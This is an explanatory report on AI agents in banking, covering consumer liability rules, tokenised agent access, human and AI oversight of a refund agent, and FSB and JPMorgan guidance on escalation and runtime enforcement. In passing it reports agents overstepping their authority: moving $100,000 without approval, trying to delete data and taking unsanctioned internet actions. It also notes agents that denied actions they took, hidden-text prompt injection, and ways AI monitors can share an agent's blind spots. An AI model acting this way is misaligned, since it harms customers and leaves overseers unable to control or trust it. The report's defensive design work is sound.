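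There is little evidence so far that customers' agents have caused harm. Axios reported in October that some agents had phoned banks' call centres or appeared to act beyond their instructions. But Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News found no confirmed customer losses in the Axios and Reuters reports. The law firm Jones Walker relays a more serious case, in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 without the customer's full approval. The firm names neither the bank nor the agent, so the case shows what banks fear but is weaker evidence of how often it happens.

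### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their personal accounts. They don't cover company accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

A customer whose login is stolen and used to send $5,000 loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. The limit rises to $500 if they report it later (Benton 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). A customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first such transfer can be liable without limit for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

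An agent that already has the customer's login gets different treatment. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* (2019) covers customers who give someone, such as a relative or co-worker, their login and let that person make transfers. If the person exceeds the authority given, the customer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If the same rule applies to agents, a customer whose agent wrongly sends $5,000 loses all of it.

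So Wells Fargo's terms on agents that exceed their instructions may mostly repeat existing law, though it is unclear whether software can be the "person" in the rule. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as that person, with the same result for the customer, or it might decide that a rule about relatives and co-workers doesn't apply to AI agents.

Banks have less freedom to change the rest because, under the Act, no agreement can waive a consumer's rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces much of US consumer finance law, explains this in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021). The table applies these rules to agents, assuming that an agent or its maker counts as a person.

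| What happens | Who probably bears the loss | Can the bank's terms make the customer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its instructions | The customer | The law already does |
| The customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent, and it makes another transfer | The bank | No |
| A hacker steals the login from the agent's maker and uses it | The bank, above the customer's $50 or $500 | No |
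| A fraudster tricks the customer into giving a login to a fake agent | The bank, above the same limits | No |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a genuine agent pay a fraudster | Unclear | Only if the transfer counts as authorised |

Citigroup's term on hacking therefore looks hard to enforce for personal accounts. The CFPB's examples of unauthorised transfers include almost the same case, in which a fraudster hacks a company and uses a login that a customer shared with it. Even if the customer shared the login carelessly, the bank can't use that negligence to increase the customer's liability. The CFPB's FAQs are guidance and a court could disagree with them, but the ban on waivers is in the statute.

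A similar limit applies to Wells Fargo's demand for proof. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on. Under the commentary, a customer who told only the agent is still liable, but one who told the bank is not, even without a screenshot. The bank can ask for proof but may not delay its investigation while waiting for it.

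The hidden-text case is the hardest of the five. The customer gave the agent the login, which suggests the customer should bear the loss, but a fraudster caused the transfer and took the money. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law in court, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) had warned in January that banks might unwittingly cover agents' errors, because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. That argument is stronger when the bank sends the wrong amount than when it carries out the agent's instruction exactly.

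New York's top banking regulator opened an inquiry on 3 December into how companies use agents in financial services and what controls they have. The inquiry may lead to new consumer safeguards, according to Hill (2026) in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*.

### A separate identity for the agent

Much of the difficulty comes from the shared password, which banks already know how to avoid. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets a customer appoint a human delegate, such as a relative who helps with bills. The delegate gets a separate username and password, with permission either to view the account or to make specified transactions, and the customer can have the delegate removed. The customer is still responsible for everything the delegate does, but the separate login lets the bank tell which of them acted.

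An equivalent for agents would work in roughly this way:

1. The customer logs in on the bank's own site and chooses what the agent may do, for example read balances and pay existing billers up to $200 a week.
2. The bank issues the agent a token, a digital key that carries only those permissions. The agent never sees the password.
3. The bank checks each request against the token's limits and records it under the agent's name.
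4. For a payment that needs approval, the bank asks the customer in its own app, which the agent cannot operate.
5. The customer or the bank cancels the token when either wants the agent to stop. The password and any other apps keep working.

If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the surest way to remove the agent is to change the password. A token would settle many disputes about proof, because the customer would withdraw permission inside the bank's own system. A token would not stop an agent from paying the wrong biller $150, because that amount is within the limit.

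Some companies have built or are planning authorised ways for customers' agents to connect. In a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks pointed out that American Express has an authorised connection in Muse through which customers can grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks wants banks to support agents that customers direct, starting with read-only access. Schwab's planned connection would use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, and Schwab would set the permissions so that agents could not move money. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent announce that it is acting for a customer, though a malicious agent would have no reason to use it.

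Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and the bank is working on this with agent providers. An approved connection also helps with third-party risk management, because the bank can demand tests, notice of changes and compensation before it issues the first token.

The rules for such connections are unsettled. In October 2024 the CFPB required banks to share account data for free with third parties that customers authorise. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the April 2026 compliance date for the largest banks passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026 but has not published a final rule. According to National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. The answers could determine whether agents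 can access the data and how much it would cost.

### Security or cheap deposits?

Banks say they restrict customers' agents because logins can be stolen, agents can exceed their instructions, and liability is uncertain. The Paypers (2026) reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Critics think banks also want to stop agents from moving customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more.

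Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argued on 27 September that banks could lose much of the cheap funding they lend out if every household used agents to get the best return on its cash. He compared the average American checking account, which pays 0.1%, with 11 online accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A $10,000 balance would earn $10 a year in the average checking account and up to $500 in the online accounts.

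Alongside Slok's warning, The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of these deposits would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

Both calculations describe an extreme case. Slok assumes that every household uses an agent, while Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says most people do not know what agents are. The $47 billion cost is based on banks having to pay 3% on every dollar, including money that customers keep for next week's bills. If they had to pay that rate on only a tenth of the balances, the cost would be about $4.7 billion. Agents also need permission to move the money. When Plaid announced its connection to Muse, it described viewing balances and transactions but did not mention transfers, according to World Journal's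 *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了*.

A smaller shift could still matter to banks. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* reports that Ebrahim Poonawala, a Bank of America analyst, called the movement of spare cash to better-paying accounts a real threat to the industry's interest margins. JPMorgan is testing a tool, Smart Cash, that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more. A bank that offers such a tool can decide which accounts the tool considers.

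The two motives are hard to separate because blocking an agent serves both. Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps years before Muse. In 2019, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* described Cushion, an app that logged in to customers' accounts and used a chatbot to dispute bank fees. Cushion had won almost $1 million in refunds when a large bank urged it to use an approved intermediary instead of logging in directly. Its founder feared that the switch would stop the app from disputing fees. The bank's concern about passwords was reasonable, but the switch would also have protected its fee income.

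Wells Fargo is some evidence against the critics' view, since it is one of the three banks in the $47 billion calculation and has not shut agents out. A better test would be whether banks let agents transfer money to another account in the customer's own name. Such transfers are of little use to a thief if the bank verifies who owns the other account, but they are how low-interest deposits would leave. If a bank let agents make limited bill payments through a secure connection but still refused those transfers, security would be a weak explanation for the refusal.

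## Can people keep up with an agent's decisions?

Brian Moynihan's rule that a person should approve any money leaving an account could work for a customer who pays a few bills a week. A bank's own agents make many more decisions. The refund agent in the earlier example issues 43,200 refunds a day, so the bank has to choose which ones a person will look at and when.

A person can step in at three points. Under separate approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for someone to accept it. Under supervision, the agent acts on its own while a person watches for signs of trouble and can intervene. Under review afterwards, staff examine actions the agent has already taken.

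The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers all three in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It calls separate approval "human-in-the-loop" and supervision "human-on-the-loop". For very autonomous agents it suggests "human-in-command", where people decide how much freedom an agent gets and set its guardrails but do not look at individual decisions. Customers can also start a review by appealing a decision such as a loan denial, but appeals would reveal few of the refund agent's overpayments.

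### Approving every refund

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each refund, approving a day's refunds takes 1,440 hours, or 180 eight-hour shifts. The bank would need 450 clerks to do the agent's whole job by hand, so checking the agent would take 40% as many people.

Refunds arrive at 30 a minute and each takes 120 seconds to review, so 60 reviewers have to be working around the clock. If only 50 turn up, the queue grows by 300 refunds an hour. They can stop it growing by spending 100 seconds on each refund, and a manager with customers waiting will probably encourage them to.

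Full approval also usually costs more than it saves. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour (an invented figure), each check costs $1. With an average refund of $80, checking every refund saves money only when more than 1.25% of them are wrong, even if reviewers catch every mistake. It would be worth the cost during the 2% fault, but on an ordinary day with an error rate of 0.1%, the bank would spend $1 per refund to prevent an average of 8 cents in losses.

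The FSB's example of a suitable use is approving health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. People can also stay in the loop by approving something that happens less often. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large international bank in the FSB's draft that uses an agent to propose fraud detection rules. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, too many for any team to read, but its fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from a year earlier.

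That fall is weak evidence that the approval step works, because the bank does not report how many bad rules the analysts rejected or what losses would have been without the agent. The arrangement is still sensible because a rule is short, it stays the same until somebody changes it, and analysts can test it on past transactions first. The refund agent's decisions are harder to cover with a single approval. Staff could approve the refund policy once, but the 2% fault is in how the agent applies it to each case.

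A reviewer who approves only the final action can also miss where a mistake began. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's report on the FSB's draft. If the reviewer also spent five seconds on each of 20 steps behind a refund, the two-minute check would take nearly four minutes.

### Supervising and sampling

Supervision needs far fewer people, but they need something to alert them to problems. In the FSB's example, a chatbot answers routine questions by itself and alerts staff when software detects frustration in a customer's messages or when requests exceed its capacity. A wrongly granted refund would trigger neither alert, because the customer is not frustrated and the fault does not change how many requests arrive. The FSB warned in its draft that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff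 knowing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. For the refund agent, the bigger problem is that staff would not know, since the bank can revoke the agent's access in moments.

Staff could find out by reviewing a random sample. A 1% sample of the agent's refunds is 432 a day, or about 14 hours of work for two people. The table shows the average time before that sample includes a wrong refund, assuming staff review refunds as they happen.

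| Share of refunds that are wrong | Wrong refunds a day | Average time until the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 864 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.3 days |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 4 | 23 days |

The 2% fault is almost certain to appear in the sample within a day. Confirming that the rate has doubled from 1% takes about two days, because the bank needs to sample some 800 refunds. An error that affects one refund in 10,000 would take an average of 23 days to appear, and the bank would have to wait about 69 days for a 95% chance of sampling one.

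In all three rows, the agent makes about 100 wrong refunds, on average, for each one in the sample, because that ratio depends only on the sampling rate. A hundred wrong refunds cost $8,000, which a large bank can easily bear. If the agent instead sent payments of $50,000, a hundred wrong ones would cost $5 million. The sample size should therefore depend on what one mistake costs as well as how often mistakes occur, and for some kinds of action the bank needs to review every one.

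### When should an agent stop and ask?

A bank can focus its reviewers on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. It can do this by setting escalation triggers, which are conditions under which an agent must stop and ask a person. JPMorgan Chase says in the fifth practice of its letter to the FSB, "Escalation Boundaries", that these triggers should take account of an action's consequences, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive it is and how it affects people outside the firm. Depending on the risk, the firm might prohibit the action, require one or two people to approve it, or add some other control.

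The letter gives no thresholds. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| What the bank considers | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A refund takes a customer's total for the month above $500 | One person approves |
| Value | A single refund is above $5,000 | Two people approve |
| Reversibility | The money would go to an account other than the one charged | One person approves |
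| Sensitivity | The claim involves a death in the family or suspected abuse | Trained staff take over the case |
| Effect outside the bank | The agent wants to send one message to more than 50 customers | One person approves the message |
| Purpose | The agent tries to change a customer's phone number | The bank's systems refuse |

The first condition uses a monthly total because a limit on single refunds is easy to avoid. A fraudster who knows that the agent escalates refunds above $500 can make three claims of $400.

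Value is the easiest of these to measure, but reversibility often matters more. If the agent mistakenly credits $600 to a customer's account, the bank may be able to correct the entry the next day. If it emails one customer's statements to another, the bank cannot make them private again. Staff can review reversible actions afterwards with little lost, so approvals are best kept for irreversible ones.

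Every 1% of refunds that the agent escalates adds 14.4 hours of review a day. Suppose 1% of refunds are above $500 and 5% are above $300. Lowering the threshold from $500 to $300 would add 58 hours of review a day, or about seven shifts. It would do almost nothing about the 2% fault, since those refunds are of ordinary size.

A trigger based on low confidence seems better suited to the 2% fault. The FSB's draft suggests that a system might report its confidence so that people can step in when it is low. This works when the evidence is unclear, such as when a receipt is illegible, but less well when the agent has misinterpreted a rule, because it may apply the wrong rule and still report full confidence.

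A trigger is also harder to bypass when a system outside the agent applies it. A payment system can check a refund against a $500 limit regardless of what the agent concludes. If the agent decides when to ask, somebody may be able to talk it out of asking. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test from the FSB's final report, conducted at a large life insurer, in which people manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Triggers that depend on judgement, such as recognising a bereavement, are hard to move out of the agent entirely, though a second system can look for the same signs.

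JPMorgan Chase calls human approval an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, but says human review may have practical limits for agents, especially groups of agents. If one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third, the person who approves the last action may not know what the first agent was allowed to do. The bank therefore recommends recording who authorised each material action, within what scope, and how that authority changed along the way.

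### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

All the figures so far hold only if reviewers recognize every wrong refund they look at. Automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much) and approval fatigue (the loss of care that comes from approving one request after another) make that less likely. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who handles 240 refunds in a shift meets a wrong one about once every four shifts. After approving a thousand correct refunds in a row, few reviewers would read the next one as carefully as the first.

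The FSB lists overreliance among the problems that banks should prevent, but neither its practice on human oversight nor JPMorgan Chase's letter gives figures for how often reviewers approve an agent's mistakes. A bank therefore has to measure for itself how much protection its human approvers provide.

Approval rates are an obvious first check on whether reviewers are keeping up. The FSB's draft recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also recommends investigating overrides that suggest a deeper fault in the agent. JPMorgan Chase would review patterns of approvals, modifications, escalations and overrides, and change the form of oversight if the current one isn't working.

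These rates are hard to interpret unless the bank knows roughly how often the agent is wrong. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a careful reviewer would approve all 240 refunds in fewer than one shift in 100, so a perfect approval record is a reason to talk to the reviewer. At 0.1%, the same reviewer would approve all 240 in about four shifts out of five. A high override rate is ambiguous too, since the reviewer may be rejecting refunds that customers were owed.

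A more direct test is to plant some wrong refunds in the queue and block them from being paid. The bank knows which refunds it planted, so it can count how many the reviewers catch. Small tests are imprecise. If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and it takes around 100 planted errors to know the rate to within 10 percentage points. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch an $80,000 refund for a late fee may still miss more realistic errors.

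A bank can use planted errors to measure how much human approval helps. If reviewers check every refund and catch 60% of errors, the share of refunds that are wrong falls from 2% to 0.8%. Each day, the bank would spend 1,440 hours on review and still pay 346 wrong refunds.

Reviewers do better when they have time, information and a reason to look closely. The FSB says they need enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. A bank that pays reviewers by the number of refunds they clear gives them a reason to approve refunds without checking them. The FSB also advises assigning monitoring of a live system to staff who did not help design it.

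The information should come from the bank's records instead of the agent's summary, since some of Huyut's agents denied actions they had taken. For a sample of refunds, the bank could also hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has reached one independently. This takes longer, but it prevents the reviewer from simply agreeing with the agent.

A bank that buys its agent may have little control over what its reviewers see, because the supplier often designs the screen they use. The FSB's draft tells banks to check before buying whether a system allows effective oversight, and to ask how much human oversight the supplier provides when it releases a new version of the model.

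### Can an AI monitor do better than people?

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks another AI system's actions, an arrangement banks also call "AI-in-the-loop". The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers told the FSB that firms had found it "even more accurate than human oversight in certain contexts". The two groups added that it needs set triggers for bringing in people, and human monitoring at defined stages.

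Of the two claims, the one about coverage is much easier to support. A monitor can check all of the agent's refunds, while people can check only a sample. The table shows how different kinds of oversight would handle the 2% fault in a day, if the monitor checks each refund before the bank pays it.

| Oversight | Wrong refunds caught | Wrong refunds missed | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
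| People check 1% of refunds and never make a mistake | 9 | 855 | 1.98% |
| A monitor checks all refunds and misses half of the errors | 432 | 432 | 1% |
| A monitor checks all refunds and misses 10% of the errors | 778 | 86 | 0.2% |

Even a bad monitor catches far more wrong refunds than reviewers who never make a mistake but see only one refund in a hundred. This comparison slightly understates the value of the reviews, because a sample mainly serves as a warning. Once reviewers find several wrong refunds in a morning, the bank can pause the agent and prevent more of them.

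In their letter, the two groups give no evidence for the claim about accuracy, that a monitor is right more often than a person who looks at the same case. They do not say which banks found this, in which contexts, or how many errors the people and the monitors missed. They also represent banks that would save money by using fewer reviewers. The claim could well be true for some tasks, such as comparing a refund with a 40-page fee schedule late at night.

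A fair test would give trained reviewers and the monitor the same cases, with known answers. It would report missed errors and false alarms for each, and include faults that nobody had told the monitor to look for. Huyut's experiment comes closest, although it had no human reviewers. Adding a second copy of the same model as a reviewer removed about a third of the violations, well short of the 90% in the last row of the table. At that rate, the refund agent's 2% fault would fall to 1.3%. The experiment used models that a bank could run on its own computers, so a stronger monitor might do better.

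According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions reported in May 2026 that some of its members were also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which it calls "AI as a judge". The experiments show that these regulators take the method seriously, but provide little evidence of how well it works.

#### False alarms

A monitor still needs reviewers to deal with what it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong refunds and also flags 1% of correct ones. On a normal day, when 0.1% of refunds are wrong, it raises about 470 alerts, only 39 of them for real errors. Reviewing the alerts at two minutes each takes nearly 16 hours. That is manageable, but 11 out of every 12 alerts are false, so reviewers may learn to dismiss them. Knight Capital's staff generally left such warnings unread.

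The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers say that certain measures should prompt a person to step in, including the results of an agent's work, its speed and its use of computing resources. Limits on speed and resource use are useful against a runaway agent like Knight's router. The 2% fault doesn't change the agent's speed or resource use, so the bank would have to rely on the monitor's review of individual cases.

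#### Why the monitor has to be independent

The remaining error rate depends on how the monitor performs on this particular agent's mistakes:

remaining error rate = agent's error rate × share of this agent's errors that the monitor misses

A supplier might test a monitor on thousands of assorted errors and find that it misses 10%. If the refund agent's errors are like those in the test, the monitor cuts the 2% error rate to 0.2%. But if the monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it may miss half of this agent's errors, and the rate falls only to 1%. The bank would then lose about $35,000 a day instead of the $7,000 it expected, even though the monitor's advertised accuracy is the same.

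A monitor can miss 50% of an agent's errors even if it catches most kinds of error well. Suppose half of the agent's errors come from misreading one clause of the refund policy, and the monitor runs on the same foundation model and misreads the clause the same way. It might miss 90% of those errors and 10% of the others, or 50% overall.

Shared information can have the same effect as a shared model. If the monitor reads the agent's summary instead of the customer's records, it inherits any errors the agent made. Malicious text hidden in a claim may also mislead both the agent and the monitor.

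A bank can make a monitor more independent by using a different developer's model, giving it direct access to the records, and writing its instructions separately. But using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee independence. All four models in Huyut's tests miscounted dates, so one could easily have approved another's mistake. A program is a better monitor than a second AI model for checks it can do exactly, such as those involving dates.

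The bank can measure how many errors its monitor misses by having people check a sample of the refunds it has passed. A 1% sample would turn up about six wrong refunds a week if the monitor misses 10% of errors, and about 30 if it misses half. Sampling is a better use of two reviewers than approving refunds one by one, because it can reveal a weakness that the monitor's own reports would not show.

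### How the FSB changed its advice

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 and its final report on 15 October. In the draft, it accepted that people could not watch every agent in real time as the number of agents grew. It said monitoring might need to be continuous or done by AI, while firms and individuals stayed accountable. It was stricter where agents handle money, especially customers' money. Controls for those agents included approval by one or two people above a set value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and a record of every transaction. A person who executed every refund would handle as many as a person who approved every refund, so putting someone between the refund agent and the payment system would be practical only above some threshold.

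The draft also suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as their use spreads, and treat them as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase objected in its July letter. It agreed that some controls might resemble those for staff, but wanted firms to focus on making an agent's actions traceable, holding people accountable for them and matching oversight to the risk.

The phrase has some use as a reminder that each agent needs an identity, a set of permissions and a manager. Some banks already give agents separate identities and manage their access much as they do for human users, according to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers. But a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may expect too much of it. A clerk who handles ordinary refunds well will usually notice an unusual one and ask about it, but an agent may do neither.

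The FSB dropped the phrase from the final report. It now says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, as CNA reported. The FSB also added that an agent's behaviour can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Firms therefore have a reason to revisit the triggers and the form of oversight when an agent changes.

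The FSB also strengthened its advice on human oversight in the final report, where it calls more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. CNA reports that the FSB attributed the changes on agents to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. The triggers and the removal of "synthetic employees" match what JPMorgan Chase had asked for, though the draft already included approval for high-risk actions.

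The forms of oversight in the FSB's final report still include having people respond to alerts from AI monitors and having people step in only when they distrust a result, according to La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos*. Firms may also need to forbid some actions altogether, such as those that exceed the risk a bank is willing to take.

All 12 practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects larger firms and riskier uses to need stronger versions. A bank therefore still has to choose its own thresholds and find out how many mistakes its reviewers and monitors miss.

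## How do banks propose to limit what an agent can do?

A bank can restrict what an agent is able to do, in addition to having reviewers and AI monitors judge the actions it proposes or has taken. These restrictions make some mistakes impossible and let others happen only if someone approves the action. JPMorgan Chase's July 2026 letter to the FSB lists eight practices for governing agents, several of which apply before an action or as it takes effect.

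| Practice | Purpose | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attribution and traceability | Show which agent acted and why | Throughout |
| 2. Environmental constraints and containment | Limit the systems, data and other agents it can reach | Before an action |
| 3. Identity, delegated authority and least privilege | Give it only the access its approved task needs | Before an action |
| 4. Zero trust and runtime enforcement | Check each action against its authority | As the action is about to take effect |
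| 5. Escalation boundaries | Send some actions to a person | As the action is about to take effect |
| 6. Evaluation, validation and continuous assurance | Test the whole workflow | Before launch and during use |
| 7. Circuit breakers, resiliency and human override | Pause, restrict or stop the agent | When something goes wrong |
| 8. Named human accountability | Make identifiable people responsible | Throughout |

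The bank does not want to apply every control to every agent. It contrasts an agent that summarises internal research for analysts with one that, like the refund agent, reads customers' messages, sees their personal information and can act outside the bank.

### Attribution and containment

Attribution means being able to tell an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. Suppose the refund agent, an older refund program and three clerks all send payments through one shared account. If a payment is wrong, the log can't show which of them sent it. If the agent has its own identifier, staff can pull up just its 43,200 refunds for the day.

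JPMorgan Chase would also record who or what started, approved, configured or supervised the agent. It calls attribution the foundation of the other preventive controls. For example, a payment system can't apply the agent's $500 limit to a request unless it can identify the agent as the sender.

Containment limits where an agent runs and what it can reach. The refund agent needs the claims database, the fee records, a route to the payment system, and a messaging service that sends only to customers' registered addresses. It does not need the open web or the mortgage files, so the bank can block both. If text hidden in a claim causes the agent to try to send customer records to a stranger, the attempt fails because the agent has no way to reach that person.

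In October 2026, three US agencies gave similar advice to organisations that train and test agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They recommended least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), computers that run one job and are then discarded, and short lists of permitted network connections. They also advised organisations to plan for agents that frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A bank should therefore test that its restrictions work instead of trusting the settings.

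A secure boundary is not enough if an agent has too much access inside it. In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes this to access that was broader than the agents' intended authority.

### Identity and least privilege

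Banks already give ordinary programs their own accounts, but those programs follow fixed instructions. JPMorgan Chase points out that an agent chooses its own tools, systems and actions, so the bank has to identify the agent and also decide what it may do, in which circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence.

An agent might have its own identity, represent a person, or act as a privileged part of the bank's systems. The letter says these arrangements have different implications but does not explain how to choose among them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the technology firm KloudStax, suggests choosing according to whether the agent serves the company as a whole or a particular person.

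The refund agent does a job for the bank, so it would run under its own identity, with permission to handle only refunds. An assistant that looks up files for a loan officer works for one person, so each of its requests would carry both its own identity and the officer's, and it could do only what both are allowed to do. If the officer may see everything about 200 clients and the bank has approved the assistant for loan files only, the assistant could open only the loan files of those 200 clients.

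Thakker rules out lending the agent the officer's login, which would cause the same problems as a customer sharing a password with an agent. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise wrote in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them.

A bank can also limit how long an agent's access lasts. Suppose the bank has 10 million customers and the refund agent holds a permanent password to their records. Anyone who stole the password could open every customer's records. The bank could instead issue a new credential for each claim, which opens only one customer's records and expires after ten minutes. At 30 refunds a minute, about 300 credentials would be valid at once, so a thief who copied them all could open about 300 customers' records.

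Thakker would combine this with a proxy, a program between the agent and the bank's systems that attaches the credential to each request. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't leak it. But neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The proxy would attach the credential to the hijacker's requests too.

### One refund, step by step

The fourth practice, runtime enforcement, checks an action after the agent chooses it and before it takes effect. JPMorgan Chase bases it on "zero trust", a cybersecurity principle that no request is safe merely because of who or what sent it. The bank would apply this principle to the agent itself, users, retrieved documents, tool results and other agents. It argues that controls set before launch may not be enough for riskier agents, because some of their behaviour may appear only when they run.

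The letter leaves the technical design open. In one possible version, a separate program called a policy service decides on every payment. Suppose a customer complains that the bank charged an $80 late fee twice:

1. **Proposal.** The agent reads the claim and proposes an $80 refund to the account charged. It can't make the payment itself.
2. **Identity.** The policy service checks the agent's credential and confirms that the bank has approved this version and has not suspended it.
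3. **Delegated authority.** It checks that the agent may refund late fees and is handling this customer's claim.
4. **Amount.** It adds the $80 to the customer's other refunds this month and compares the total with the $500 limit.
5. **Context.** It looks in the bank's own records for two matching charges and for any earlier refund on the claim.
6. **Decision.** It allows the refund, refuses it or escalates it to a person. If it allows the refund, it issues a permission that works once, for that amount and that account.
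7. **Record.** The policy service logs the proposal, the rules it applied and its decision, and the payment system logs the result. The agent can read neither log's password and can change neither log.

The one-time permission stops the agent from getting approval for $80 and then sending $800. The policy service also has to reserve the claim while it checks a refund. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could propose the same refund in the same second, and neither check would find an earlier payment.

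The agent can explain its reasons in the proposal, but the service, like a human reviewer, should take its facts from the bank's records.

NIST's ten design tenets for agent identity systems, published on 27 October 2026, support this division. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They also call for minimal, temporary access and a record that reveals any tampering.

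With the refund agent's limits and escalation triggers, the policy service would give these answers:

| The agent proposes to | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the duplicate $80 fee | Allow | It meets every rule |
| Refund it again an hour later | Refuse | The bank has already paid the claim |
| Refund $620 | Escalate | It exceeds the $500 monthly limit |
| Send the $80 to a different account | Escalate | The money would not return to the account charged |
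| Change the customer's phone number | Refuse | The agent has no authority to do it |
| Refund an $80 fee that the customer owed | Allow | No rule covers the agent's misjudgement |

The service works well against an attacker who hides instructions in a claim, because it never reads the claim. The attacker might still use those instructions to make the agent issue an ordinary-looking refund, as in the last row.

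### When one agent calls another

Suppose a customer service agent passes a complaint to a refund agent, which asks a third agent to read the customer's bank statement. Each agent should pass on only the part of its authority that the next one needs. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that works on identity standards, calls this "attenuated" delegation.

| Agent | What it can read | What it can pay | Access expires after |
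|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | This customer's account | Up to $500 | 30 minutes |
| Refund agent | The claim and the two fees | Up to $80, to the account charged | 10 minutes |
| Statement reader | One statement | Nothing | 1 minute |

The bank's systems can enforce this with a simple rule:

authority in this call = authority the caller passes on ∩ authority of the agent it calls

The symbol ∩ means what the two have in common. The common part can't be larger than either, so authority stays the same or shrinks at every step. The refund agent may normally pay up to $500 without asking, but here it can pay only $80. If the statement contains hidden text ordering a $5,000 refund, the order carries no authority when the reader passes it on, because the reader can't make payments.

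Without the rule, the refund agent might act on the reader's message using its own, wider authority. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged program exploits a more privileged one.

When a limit is a dollar amount, the rule doesn't cap what the agents can spend in total. A customer service agent with authority for $500 could call five refund agents and give each a $500 limit. Together they could pay out $2,500 without any of them exceeding its limit. The bank can prevent this by counting every payment made by agents in the chain toward one shared limit.

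Following authority through a long chain is harder than checking a single request. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that established methods assume a stable chain, while an agent may create new agents partway through a task. One proposed remedy is a transaction token, a digital pass that carries the original authorisation from one system to the next. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* lists it among the technologies NIST has suggested. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten of its tenets.

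### Who answers for the agent?

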